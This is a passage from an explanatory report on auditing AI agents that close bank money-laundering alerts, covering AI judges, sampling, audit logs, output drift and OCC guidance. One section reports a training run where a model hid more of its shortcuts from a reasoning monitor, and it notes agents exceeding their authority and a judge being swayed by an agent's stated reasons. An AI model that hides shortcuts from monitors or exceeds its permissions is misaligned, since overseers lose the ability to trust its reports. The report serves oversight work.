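| The half it is surest about | 1,000 | 4 | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| The 70% it is surest about | 1,400 | 12 | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| All of them | 2,000 | 36 | 1.8% | 2.4% |

Only the strictest threshold meets the 1% limit. The 70% threshold fails even though its error rate in the sample is below 1%, because a true error rate of 1.4% could also produce 12 errors in 1,400 files. With the strictest threshold, people would have to read about 48,500 extra closures a month. A limit of 1.5% would reduce that to about 29,000.

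More evidence can reduce abstentions. In Badshah and colleagues' system, an unsure judge first searches the web and tries again, and abstains only if it is still unsure. The bank's judge could query the company register or the café's account history before passing the file to a person. This would also help the judge catch errors that can't be detected from the original file alone.

Badshah and colleagues tested their method on trivia-style questions with small open-weight models. With an error limit of 20%, one judge accepted only about 45% of the answers in one dataset before searching the web. The bank's limit would probably be much tighter than theirs.

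The guarantee depends on new closures resembling the labelled ones. If the bank launches a new payment product, or launderers change their methods, the judge may be just as confident but wrong more often. Similarly, if reviewers had labelled files from only one region, the 1% limit would hold only for that region.

Even when the limit holds, it applies to the average across all closures. The judge could be wrong about 0.5% of personal accounts and 10% of cafés and still meet the limit, provided cafés were rare enough. Trying many thresholds and keeping the best one also weakens the guarantee, because one of them may pass by luck. Badshah and colleagues therefore report a stricter version that accounts for the number of thresholds tried.

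### Checking the human labels

Every estimate so far assumes that the reviewers' labels are correct. Lee and colleagues do the same, assuming that people either agree or settle their disagreements by a fixed procedure. To test this assumption, the bank can have two investigators read each of the 500 passed files without seeing each other's verdict or the judge's.

Suppose each investigator marks nine files wrong, but they have only six of those files in common. They agree on 98.8% of all the files, but on only half of the 12 that at least one of them marked wrong.

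If only the six errors that both investigators found are real, the judge missed about 1,200 wrong closures. If all 12 are real, each investigator found six of the nine errors that the other found, so each probably found about two thirds of all the errors. That would make the total 13 or 14 and the number of missed closures about 2,600. Even that estimate is too low if some errors are so subtle that both investigators tend to overlook them.

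Careful reviewers miss real errors. In *Catching One in Five*, two people separately labelled 80 conversations and agreed on 72. One found 15 defects and the other found nine, with eight in common. In seven of the eight disagreements, one person had missed a real defect.

When the bank's two investigators disagree, a senior colleague should decide from the original records. The bank should still keep the first two verdicts, because the rate of disagreement shows how reliable the labels are. If senior investigators also disagree about a type of alert, the written policy is probably unclear, and more labels will not fix it. The bank should clarify the policy and, until then, have people decide those alerts.

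Double reading is also useful for some of the flagged files. If a tired reviewer dismisses a correct flag, the bank counts it as a false alarm and leaves the alert wrongly closed.

### Retesting after a change

An updated agent can make more mistakes and still score better, like version B in the earlier example. The correction doesn't prevent this if the bank keeps using the judge's old accuracy figures. If wrong closures rose from 4.2% to 5% and the judge caught only 40% of them, it would flag 2,475 closures in total. A correction that still assumed the old figure of 60% would put the error rate at 3.3%, so the agent would appear to have improved.

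Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this kind of reversal with real models. One judge, Mistral Large, marked two models' answers to biology questions. Fiedler measured the judge's quality as *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. The judge scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. Using the same judge accuracy figures for both models could make the better one look worse, with high apparent confidence.

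This distortion grows as the judge gets weaker, because the correction divides by *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1. For the bank's judge, that number is 0.595, so the correction magnifies a mismatch about 1.7 times. If the number were 0.09, the correction would magnify the mismatch about 11 times.

If the bank replaces the judge, it can test the new one on closures that people have already labelled, at almost no cost. If it changes the agent, people have to label new closures, because the old labels describe closures that the new version might not have written. The bank can run the new agent alongside the old one on live alerts, without letting it close any, and have people review the proposed closures that the judge flags and a random 500 of those it passes.

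The correction still works if the only change is that the agent makes more mistakes of the same kinds, because *q*₀ and *q*₁ stay the same. The bank can't know whether that is the only change until it has checked some new labels.

### When to stop automatic closure

The bank should decide in advance which results will stop the agent from closing alerts by itself. It could use triggers such as these:

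- **Too many errors in the random sample.** The bank expects about nine in 500 and stops automatic closure at 17. If the true rate hasn't changed, luck alone would set off this trigger in about one month in a hundred. If the rate doubled, the trigger would go off in the first month about 60% of the time.
- **A serious miss.** One closure that hid serious crime stops automatic closure for that type of alert until the bank knows why it happened.
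- **An unusual number of flags.** With 3,000 expected, chance would rarely move the total by more than about 110, although real alerts vary more than that from month to month. A drop to 2,475 could mean a better agent or a worse judge, so people would need to read more passed files to find out.
- **An untested change.** If the supplier updates the model, automatic closure waits for the new test results.
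- **A backlog.** If people haven't reviewed the flagged files within, say, ten days, the agent stops closing new ones.

Stopping the AI from closing any alerts would be very expensive. If an ordinary human review takes five minutes, 100,000 alerts would take more than 8,000 hours a month. A manager facing that cost might look for a reason to ignore the trigger. Stopping automated closure for one type of alert at a time is more practical, with enough trained investigators kept on staff to review those alerts.

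The bank also needs to test that a trigger works. In *Catching One in Five*, the judge noted suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, but none of these notes counted as a failure. The developers had set the gate to fail only when the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule, so the judge's notes and quality scores did not affect the result. The bank could plant a batch of wrong closures in a test copy of the system and check that the agent stops.

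After a halt, the bank should review earlier closures of the same kind. The OCC handbook lets examiners stop a sample early once management confirms a systemic fault, but they can't then use the partial sample to estimate an error rate. The bank can use the same rule. If the first 50 files show that the agent accepts forged invoices, reviewers should stop sampling and reopen every closure that relied on an invoice.

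### What the reviews cost

Published estimates of review time vary widely. In 2020 FinCEN estimated that reviewing a case takes about 20 minutes and writing the reasons for not filing a report takes another 25, according to Sidley's *FinCEN Looks to Financial Industry for Comment on Burden Imposed* (2020). If an employee costs $120,000 a year, as assumed earlier for Bank of America, and works 150 hours a month, one 45-minute review costs about $50.

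The monthly programme takes about 4,400 readings. People read 3,000 flagged files and 350 high-risk files once each, and 500 passed files and 25 planted files twice each. This would cost about $220,000 and need 22 people. Having people read all 100,000 closures once would cost $5 million and need 500 people.

FinCEN's times may be too low. It estimated that each suspicious activity report takes 1.98 hours, whereas the Bank Policy Institute (2024), which represents large banks, surveyed 15 of them and got 21.41 hours. Much of the difference arises because the banks divided the hours of everyone who handles alerts, investigations, filing and quality checks by the number of reports filed, so their figure includes time spent on alerts they closed. Five trade associations, BPI, ICBA, FTA, SIFMA and AGA (2024), complained that FinCEN had left out the work of reviewing alerts and turning them into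 cases. The associations want FinCEN to recognise a heavier burden, so they have a reason to prefer the higher figure.

### When another layer stops paying

The bank could always add another judge. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, propose adding one only if

gain − λ × cost > τ.

The gain is how much the panel's error falls when the bank adds the new judge, measured on labelled cases not used to fit the panel. The bank chooses λ, which converts cost into the same units as the gain, and τ, the smallest improvement worth having. A judge that only repeats the others' verdicts adds no gain, however accurate it is alone.

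This rule sometimes improved accuracy as well as cutting costs. On a test of which answer follows instructions better, it used about 3.5 judges per question and was right 73% of the time, compared with 67% for a simple panel of all seven. On two other tests it stopped after one judge. But on hard maths problems, it used fewer than two judges on average and was right 92% of the time, compared with 93% for a simple panel of all five. A firm that cares much more about errors than about cost may reasonably call every judge.

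Zhu and colleagues also use specialist judges only for certain kinds of cases. The bank might have one that checks who owns a foreign company, and call it only when money has gone abroad. The software must be able to recognise such cases before it calls the specialist, so the bank couldn't use "alerts that the agent closed wrongly" as a category.

Each judge's benefit to the bank is the number of wrong closures it catches that the existing checks would have missed. Suppose running a judge costs five cents per closure. A second judge catches only 30% of the 1,750 errors the first one missed, because their errors are correlated. A third catches 5% of what is left. Each judge also wrongly flags 0.5% of the correct closures it reads. The last column assumes that one wrong closure in five leads to a suspicious activity report.

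| Check | Files people must review | Wrong closures found | Cost per wrong closure found | Cost per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First judge's flags | 3,000 | 2,520 | $60 | $300 |
| Second judge | 1,000 | 520 | $105 | $525 |
| Third judge | 540 | 60 | $520 | $2,600 |
| Another 500 random passed files | 500 | 9 | $2,780 | $13,900 |

The bank could compare these costs with what large banks already spend on each report, which is 21.41 hours, or about $1,430 at the same hourly cost. By that standard, the second judge is worth adding but the third is not. The comparison slightly favours extra judges, because the 21.41 hours include investigating and writing the report, which the bank would still have to do after reopening an alert.

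The second judge's 30% catch rate has to be checked against errors that the first judge missed, and the random sample contains only about nine of those a month, or 36 in four months. If the second judge caught 11 of the 36, its true catch rate could be anywhere from 16% to 48%. Even at 16%, each report would cost about $750, so the decision would stay the same. If the decision were closer, it could take a year to settle.

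Each added judge also makes the labels less informative. Two judges that answer yes or no can produce four combinations of verdicts, and seven can produce 128. Zhu and colleagues warn in their companion study of panels with few labels that many combinations then have too few labelled cases to establish what those combinations mean. With 500 labels and seven judges, each combination would have about four labelled cases on average.

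The price of $1,430 is too low for serious crime. In the high-risk group, one in a hundred passed closures involves a missed serious crime, so finding one costs about $5,000. The bank might be willing to pay that to uncover a laundering network, and it should set a separate, higher price for such cases before it knows what finding them will cost.

The stopping rule shouldn't apply to the original random 500, even though they are the most expensive way in the table to find errors. Without them, the bank couldn't estimate how many errors the first judge misses or how many of those a second judge would catch, and the rule depends on both estimates.

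## Reconstructing a single AI decision from its records

Complaints, lawsuits and police inquiries usually concern a single decision rather than the thousands that an error rate describes. Suppose that in March the bank's agent closed the alert about the café. In its narrative, the agent explained the eleven payments as wedding deposits and the $46,000 transfer as payment for new ovens. The AI judge passed the closure and an analyst confirmed it. Fourteen months later the police ask about the foreign company, and an auditor has to work out why the bank closed the alert.

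### What the audit trail has to contain

The narrative won't settle the matter, because it leaves out whatever the agent overlooked. The auditor needs to see what the agent, the judge and the analyst each had in front of them in March:

| What the bank keeps | What the auditor can find out from it |
|---|---|
| The alert, account history and customer notes as they stood | Whether the café had already told the bank about catering |
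| Documents the agent retrieved, and searches that found nothing | Who owned the foreign company then, even if the register has changed since |
| The exact instructions and the version of the bank's policy | Whether a matching invoice was enough to explain a foreign transfer |
| The model version and the settings sent to the supplier | Which system made the recommendation |
| Every tool call, with its inputs, result, errors and retries | Whether the agent looked up the right company |
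| Each checker's version, criteria and verdict, or the lack of one | Whether the judge read the file at all |
| What the analyst opened and changed, and for how long | Whether the confirmation was a real check |
| The final effect in the bank's other systems | Whether the alert closed, and whether any payment was held or released |

The OCC's examiners may now consider whether a bank can reconstruct significant AI actions, according to The National Law Review.

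A log that records only which tools a model used, and omits details that look minor such as its search terms, can make different investigations look the same. In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 handle the same invented error in a bank's data three times. Each time, the model used the same four tools in the same order and escalated the case. But in the first run it searched past fixes with a slightly different term and found nothing, while in the other two it found an entry covering 50 earlier cases.

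A decision's label can also differ from what the system did. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) describes an experiment in which an older Claude model processed a trade record with a negative price three times. All three runs ended in "quarantine", but the model called the tool that refers a case to a person in only one run. A logged call doesn't establish that the referral arrived, so a bank should also keep the confirmation from the receiving system.

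The inputs have to be the exact text that the model received, because layout alone can affect its decision. *DFAH-Bench* also tested two AI gatekeepers, models that approve or block an agent's proposed action. Changing only the formatting of the data altered one gatekeeper's decisions about 8 percentage points more often than the other's, after allowing for how much each varied anyway. A summary of the file written later for the auditor would hide any effect of the original formatting.

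### How a hash chain exposes alterations

The auditor also has to know that nobody edited the records after the police called. A common safeguard is a hash chain, which relies on a hash function to turn text of any length into a short, fixed-length code called a digest. The same text always produces the same digest, and changing a single character produces a completely different one.

1. When the agent makes its first entry, the software calculates that entry's digest.
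2. The software writes this digest into the second entry, then calculates a digest of the second entry as a whole.
3. It does the same for each later entry, so that every digest depends on everything before it:

digestₙ = H(entryₙ, digestₙ₋₁),

where H is the hash function. With invented digests, shortened to four characters, part of the café's record might look like this:

| Entry | Previous digest stored in it | Its own digest |
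|---|---|---|
| Agent searches the company register | none | 7f2a |
| Register returns no match | 7f2a | c81e |
| Agent closes the alert | c81e | 04b9 |

Suppose an employee later changes the second entry to "match found". Its digest is now 5d36, but the third entry still contains c81e, so anyone who recalculates the chain will notice the mismatch. The employee could use a computer to repair the third entry and every one after it within moments. To guard against this, the bank can send the latest digest to an outsider, such as its external auditor, at the end of each day. The digest reveals nothing about customers, but a rewritten chain would no longer match it. Entries added since the last digest was sent can still be changed or deleted undetected.

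A hash chain can't show whether a log entry was correct when it was written. In Khatchadourian's older experiments, the logs recorded a temperature of zero for the Claude models (temperature controls randomness), but the requests had never included that setting. When the software couldn't find a decision in a model's answer, it filled in a default, and the logs don't show which decisions were defaults. A hash chain would not have caught either error, but it could have revealed that the software later rewrote some of the logs and left the tool results blank.

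The chain also cannot reveal an event that the software never recorded. If the agent ran a search but the logging failed, the next entry follows the last recorded one and every digest still matches.

### Comparing counts with the source systems

The bank needs a second record of the same events to find missing entries. In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian took the logs of 48 runs of two small models, deleted either the first tool call or all the calls from each, and tried several ways of detecting the deletions. Checking that the log had a valid format caught none of them. Comparing repeated runs also caught none, because the same entries were missing from each. Checking the log against a list of required tools caught half, because the tools were optional in the other runs. Comparing the log with a separate record kept by the software that carried out the calls caught every deletion, with no false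 alarms.

A bank can make the same comparison every day with totals from its other systems:

| Count from the source system | Count in the audit trail | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 alerts raised by the monitoring software | 3,988 alerts received by the agent | 12 |
| 6,150 searches on the company register's bill | 6,150 searches by the agent | 0 |
| 3,300 alerts closed in the case system | 3,291 closures with a judge's verdict | 9 |

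In this invented example, twelve alerts never reached the agent, perhaps because a file transfer failed overnight. Nine alerts closed without a verdict, possibly because the judge took too long to return one and the software continued without it. The bank should then match individual alert numbers, because one missing entry and one duplicate would leave the total unchanged.

Counts can also show that a checker handles fewer cases than its results suggest. In *DFAH-Bench*, 98% of one gatekeeper's answers contained a usable verdict, but it gave usable verdicts on only 70% of the 916 actions it should have checked. Another 259 actions came with files too large to send to it, and one got no response. The software in the experiment held back the unchecked actions. If a bank's software let them through, nearly three in ten actions would go ahead without a check, and a report covering only the gatekeeper's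 answers would omit them.

The comparison is more reliable when the two counts come from independent sources. In the deletion test, both records came from the same program, so a fault in that program could have removed an event from both. The register's bill is better evidence because another company produces it. The payments ledger is useful for the same reason. At Bank of America, comparing the money orders in the ledger with those that the monitoring software had scored might have exposed the gap years earlier.

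### Why a rerun may not reproduce the decision

Even with a complete record, running the agent again is not a safe way to check its decision to close an alert. Closing the alert a second time does not establish that the original decision was right, and a different result does not necessarily mean the bank has a problem.

Some differences have obvious causes. The foreign company may have a new owner, the bank may have revised its policy, or the supplier may have replaced the model. Most language models also generate each word partly at random, although at a temperature of zero they output the most likely word each time.

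Even at zero, the answer can change, because suppliers' computers handle many customers' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the computer adds up numbers. The order can affect the total because computers round. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 after each addition and ends at 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds up to 101. In a language model, a slight rounding difference can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and everything after that word may then change.

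In *LLM Output Drift*, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) measured how often this happens in financial work. They ran five models, now fairly old, 16 times on each task and setting, for 480 runs in all. They counted two outputs as identical only if every character matched. The table shows the share of identical outputs.

| Model | Questions about company filings, temperature 0 | The same questions, temperature 0.2 | Writing database queries, temperature 0 |
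|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| Granite 3 8B | 100% | 88% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75% | 56% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium | 56% | 25% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The two smallest models were perfectly consistent at temperature zero, though with 16 runs the true rate could be as low as 81%. Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that banks should use models of 7 to 8 billion parameters for regulated work and that very large ones are unsuitable. This goes further than their evidence, because they tested only one model of 120 billion parameters, through one provider. They also cite work by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, where a model of 235 billion parameters gave 80 different answers to 1,000 identical requests, although a difference in wording does not necessarily mean a different decision. The company traced the variation mainly to batching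 and removed it by rewriting the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them. This suggests that one cause is how providers run large models, which engineers can fix.

*DFAH-Bench* tested GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 on 100 invented cases, half of them money-laundering alerts and half errors in financial data. Each model handled every case three times. The score for each case is the share of runs that match the most common result.

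| Model | Same decision | Same tools in the same order | Same tools, inputs and results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 95% | 69% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 67% | 45% |

Both models' decisions were stable across runs, but the routes they took to reach them varied a lot. With three runs the lowest possible score is 33%, so Sonnet's 45% means that all three runs took different routes in at least 65% of cases. Some differences are trivial, such as a reworded note to a colleague, but others change the evidence, such as the search that missed 50 earlier cases.

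A single rerun often fails to show that a decision is unstable. Suppose the agent would close the café's alert nine times in ten and escalate it once. One rerun would match the original 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Khatchadourian does the same calculation for longer series and finds that, with these odds, three runs all agree 73% of the time and eight runs only 43%. An auditor who hears that a decision "reproduced" should therefore ask how many times it was rerun.

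### Making a rerun more useful

Khatchadourian and Franco recommend a temperature of zero, a fixed seed (the number that starts the random choices), a fixed order for retrieved documents, and answers in a set format. A seed is worth recording, but reusing it doesn't guarantee the same output on a supplier's computers. Restricting the agent's freedom probably helps more. In another part of *DFAH-Bench*, two small models had to make the same four lookups in every case, and all eight runs of each case with complete data gave exactly the same decision, text and tool results. A bank could use a fixed procedure like this for routine alerts, though the agent then couldn't follow an unexpected lead.

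For the café, the bank can rerun the agent against saved data from March instead of today's register. *Replayable Financial Agents* points out that if the agent makes a query it didn't make the first time, there is no saved answer. The bank has to decide in advance how to handle this. Stopping the rerun and recording where it departed from the original seems the most honest choice, since an answer from today's register would mix evidence from two dates.

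Payzun and colleagues suggest changing one component at a time to find the source of a fault. The bank could run the March file with the old model and the new policy, then with the new model and the old policy. If the file is escalated only under the new policy, the auditor has learned something about the policy that is relevant whichever model the bank uses next.

A repeatable answer can still be wrong, as with the forged invoice in the earlier example. In the test with deleted logs, the rules required one small model to escalate any difference of at least 1,000 cents, but in all three runs it chose the milder "investigate" for a difference of 2,000 cents.

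### Stated reasons and actual causes

The café's file lists the wedding deposits as the reason for closing the alert. But the agent might have closed it because the invoice matched the transfer, and added the weddings because its instructions require an explanation for incoming payments. Earnest's staff faced a similar gap between recorded and actual reasons when the menu of refusal reasons left out the variable that had affected the decision.

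Many models now write out their reasoning before they act, and this text often reveals more than the final narrative. But the model produces this text too, and training can change it separately from the model's behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts (ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

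Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, says that the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. Someone who counted only the shortcuts that were mentioned would have seen what looked like a small improvement, from 89 to 80.

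This was a small run that wasn't part of any released model. In a comparable run that hid the reasoning from the grader, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which supports the view that the penalty caused the change. According to *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi's commentary on the report, Google avoids training its models directly against the monitors that read their reasoning.

A bank that never trains a model can make a similar mistake when it writes the agent's instructions. Suppose the agent often writes that it couldn't verify an invoice, and the judge fails those files. If the team tells the agent to avoid such remarks, more files will pass even though the invoices are no better verified.

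Stated reasons can also mislead the checker. In a *DFAH-Bench* test about a customer-referral offer, one gatekeeper approved the offer after its expiry date in 18 of 20 attempts when it could read the agent's reasons, but in only 1 of 20 when it couldn't. The other gatekeeper blocked the offer in all 40 attempts. The researcher selected this single case, so the result can't show how common the problem is. Removing the reasons also shortened the file, which may have affected the verdicts. A bank can easily run its own judge with and without the agent's reasons and compare the verdicts.

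### Changing one fact to look for a cause

In a counterfactual check, a reviewer changes one fact in the file, reruns the decision and compares the results. The graduate in the earlier example was refused a loan after scoring 47 against a required 50, and the graduate's college had a default rate of 14%. If the reviewer changes only that rate to 4%, the score rises to 52 and the lender approves the loan, which shows that the college's default rate determined the outcome, whatever reason the refusal notice gave.

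In the café case, the bank could rerun the agent without the invoice. If the agent still closes the alert, the invoice probably wasn't the reason it did so the first time. If it escalates instead, the invoice mattered, and the auditor should find out whether anyone confirmed that it was genuine.

Torres and colleagues built two such checks into their system for money-laundering alerts. One looks for a small, plausible change that would alter the outcome, such as removing a high-risk counterparty. The other is the evidence-removal test mentioned earlier. The table adds results for the first check, and for a language model working alone:

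| System | Alerts with a valid change that alters the outcome | Proper adjustment after evidence is removed |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 28% | 39% |
| With retrieved evidence | 41% | 57% |
| With counterfactual checks as well | 58% | 76% |

The second column is more informative about causes because it measures how the language model itself responds. The first column counts a change as valid if it alters the verdict of a separate validator, which can be a set of rules or a simple scoring model. A system could score well there by predicting the validator's verdict, even if something else drove its own recommendation. Torres and colleagues also define a test of whether decisions stay the same after irrelevant changes, but report no result for it.

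That missing result matters because a decision can change by chance. If the agent closes the café's alert nine times in ten regardless of the invoice, one run with the invoice and one without will disagree 18% of the time, so the bank should run each version several times. Nine closures in ten with the invoice and two in ten without would be strong evidence that the invoice mattered, but nine and seven could easily be chance.

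Changing one fact at a time can miss a cause when either of two facts would have been enough. If the agent would have closed the alert based on either the invoice or the café's history of catering, it will still close the alert when the bank removes only one, so each looks irrelevant. The bank would have to remove both to see their effect. Changing a fact can also make the file contradict itself. If the bank changes a company's country but keeps its old registration number, the agent may react to the contradiction instead of the country.

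All of this requires the version of the agent that made the original decision. Results from today's agent may help in deciding whether to keep using it, but they are weak evidence about the decision made in March.

### Watching many agents while they work

Reconstruction happens after the harm, but a bank with dozens of agents also needs to see what they are doing now. If the hypothetical bank's agent makes 20 tool calls for each of its 100,000 closures a month, it averages about 46 calls a minute, day and night. Staff can't read that many, so software has to pick out the few that deserve attention.

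Reconstruction starts with an inventory that lists each agent with its purpose, owner, supplier, model version, data access, permitted actions and the person who can switch it off. An inventory that relies on staff to register their agents will miss some. The bank can look for the missing agents by comparing the inventory with the passwords and access keys it has issued and with its suppliers' bills.

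The software can then compare each agent's permissions with its actions. If the café's agent has permission to release payments but has never released one, the bank can withdraw the permission without disrupting the agent's work. If the agent opens the files of 40 unrelated customers while working on one alert, somebody should investigate immediately, even though each access was within its permissions. Limits on what an agent may do in a single case catch this better than a general list of allowed tools.

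The bank should also track how often people override each agent, separately for each type of alert. Suppose analysts normally reverse 4% of recommendations, but the rate for foreign transfers, which make up 5% of alerts, jumps to 12%. The overall rate rises only to 4.4%, a change that is easy to miss. A falling rate is harder to interpret. If overrides halve in the same month that the queue doubles and review times shrink, the analysts are probably checking less carefully. If review times hold steady and the analysts still catch planted mistakes, the agent may have improved.

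A case is hardest to trace when several companies handle it. One supplier may provide the monitoring software, another the agent, a third the model and a fourth the company register. Each keeps its own log, with its own case numbers. If the agent was working on fifty alerts in the same minute, an auditor will struggle to match these logs by name and time. To solve this, the bank should give each alert an identifier when the monitoring software raises it, and require every supplier to include that identifier in its log entries. The companies' clocks must also be synchronized, or the judge's verdict may appear to come before the narrative it judged.

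### What complete records cost

Storage is cheap. If each alert produces 2 megabytes of text, including everything the model received at each step, 100,000 alerts a month produce 200 gigabytes, or 12 terabytes over five years. At an assumed $25 per terabyte per month, the bank would pay about $300 a month once it held five years of records, compared with $220,000 for the human reviews in the worked example. Scanned documents take more space, and systems that can search the records instantly cost much more, so the bank might keep only recent months in those systems. To save space, it can also store a policy document once and have each alert's record refer to it by its digest.

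Torres and colleagues suggest running the full set of checks only on the riskiest or most ambiguous alerts, with one or two counterfactuals for each.

Privacy is a more difficult problem. The café's record contains the names and payments of eleven people who may never have dealt with the bank, along with anything the agent found about them online. A thief could steal any copy of the record, or a curious employee could read it. In the system Torres and colleagues built, a label on each piece of evidence determines who may see it, and the retrieval step withholds restricted items from the model. The results of counterfactual checks need protection too, because a note that the agent would have closed the alert if the transfer had been $5,000 smaller would help a launderer even more than an investigator.

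Removing an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain, so a bank that will have to delete personal data can keep the data outside the chain and put only its digest inside. When the bank deletes the data, the digest stays and the chain still matches. But somebody could recover a short item, such as an account number, by calculating the digest of every possible number until one matched. To prevent this, the software adds a long random code to the data before calculating the digest, and later deletes the code together with the data. After that, the bank can still show that a record existed and that nobody altered the rest of the chain, but it can no longer reconstruct the decision, so it has to choose how long it wants to be able to do so.

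Suppliers' secrecy can leave gaps in the records that the bank can't fill. A supplier may provide only a summary of a model's reasoning, change the software around the model without notice, or withdraw the version that closed the café's alert. Even a court might not order full disclosure, as in the UnitedHealth case. Contracts can help. The National Law Review advises banks to consider terms on material changes, audit rights and cooperation with investigations, and a bank could also require the supplier to keep old versions available for a set period.

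A bank can also run an open-weight model on its own computers and keep an exact copy for as long as it likes. The best of these models are some months behind the leading ones in ability, and the bank would have to control batching itself to get repeatable answers. When someone may demand an explanation years later, as with a refused loan or a closed high-risk alert, a slightly weaker model that the bank can still run may be the better choice.

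## What bank and insurance supervisors ask for

American banks used to test their models under guidance that the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued in 2011. In April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2 and the OCC calls Bulletin 2026-13. It doesn't cover generative or agentic AI, so it leaves out both the agents that investigate alerts and the language models that judge them. In November the OCC published a guide to such systems, but the guide is for the OCC's own examiners and banks don't have to follow it.

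### What the April guidance leaves out

The agencies left out generative and agentic models because such models are "novel and rapidly evolving" (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026). The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to produce numerical estimates, so software that follows fixed rules without any such theory doesn't count.

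Bank of America's Event Processor, whose threshold was based on "stakeholder judgment", would probably fall outside this definition too. A bank could use a fixed rule to raise the alert about the café, an AI agent to investigate it and an AI judge to check the closure, and the main American guidance on testing models would cover none of the three. The agencies also withdrew a 2021 statement on how model-risk principles apply to anti-money-laundering systems.

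This matters less in practice than it suggests, because the guidance sets no enforceable standards even for the models it covers, and the agencies won't criticise a bank for departing from it. The Bank Secrecy Act still requires banks to have their anti-money-laundering programmes tested independently, whatever software they use.

Not all bankers welcomed this gap in the guidance. American Banker's opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complained that bankers would have to work out how to handle agentic AI themselves. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in May that she expected other risk-management and governance practices to fill the gap, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*. The agencies also promised to ask the industry for information about its use of AI.

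### The OCC's guide for examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued Bulletin 2026-54, a framework for examining how banks use what it calls "super intelligence". The term is the federal government's new name for artificial intelligence in general, under an executive order from the autumn, and doesn't imply superhuman abilities. The OCC says it prepared the framework "with the assistance of SI", according to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026).

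The framework has 16 components in six groups, or pillars. The last column below applies each pillar to the café:

| Pillar | What examiners consider | A question about the café's alert |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | May the agent close the alert, or only recommend closing it? |
| Risk | What happens if it is wrong | Could the bank recover the $46,000? |
| Control | Safeguards against bad actions | Can the agent reach accounts it doesn't need? |
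| Oversight | Who monitors it and who is accountable | Which executive answers for wrong closures? |
| Resilience | Whether the bank can contain and repair a failure | Can the bank halt the agent and find every similar closure? |
| Assurance | Evidence that the controls work | Who has tested the AI judge? |

Examiners can also place each use of AI in one of four tiers. Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026) sets them out:

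| Tier | Typical features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Critical | Acts directly, wholly or partly by itself; hard to reverse; high impact | Autonomous payments, real-time credit decisions, release of fraud holds |
| 2: High | Acts directly or carries great weight in a decision; a person monitors it | AI-assisted underwriting, decisions on money-laundering alerts, messages an agent sends to customers |
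| 3: Moderate | Supports a decision that a person must approve; reversible | Summaries for credit memos, research |
| 4: Low | No customer or financial data; no direct action | General staff questions, ordinary coding help |

Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists seven factors that the tier depends on: the consequences of the decision, whether the bank can reverse it, the impact on customers or finances, autonomy, the sensitivity of the data, explainability, and where the system came from. Technical sophistication is not one of them. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

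A system may belong in a different tier from the one that lists its use as an example. Money-laundering alerts are listed in Tier 2, where a person monitors the system, but the agent in the worked example closes 100,000 alerts a month without anyone approving them, which is closer to the description of Tier 1. The bank can reopen an alert, but it probably can't recall money that has already gone abroad. Similarly, "AI-assisted underwriting" is in Tier 2, but if the underwriter approves every recommendation within seconds, the AI is in effect making the real-time credit decisions that belong in Tier 1.

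The framework gives no scoring formula and attaches no fixed controls to any tier, according to the National Law Review. Higher tiers "may warrant" tighter limits on autonomy, more testing and closer human oversight.

### When a correct result still counts as a failure

Under the purpose pillar, a bank may write down what an agent is and isn't designed to do, which data it may use and when it must stop and ask. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) quotes the OCC's suggestion that banks put these limits "in terms that can be tested rather than as a general capability description". For example, a bank can test whether an agent follows the rule "the agent may close alerts about personal accounts, and must refer any transfer abroad above $10,000", but it can't test a description like "the agent helps with alerts".

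If an agent acts outside its approved purpose, examiners may treat this as a control failure even when the result looks reasonable. Suppose the agent reviewing the café's alert was allowed only to recommend a decision, but a software error let it close the alert itself, and the café turned out to be innocent. The closure was right, but the limit on the agent's authority had failed, and the same error could let the agent close an alert on a guilty customer.

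This is one of the most useful ideas in the framework, because a bank can check whether an agent acted within its permissions without knowing the right decision in each case. Software can count the alerts an agent closed without permission by comparing the log with the list of permitted actions, whereas investigators have to rework a sample of cases to estimate how many it closed wrongly. The comparison covers all cases, costs little and doesn't rely on another language model.

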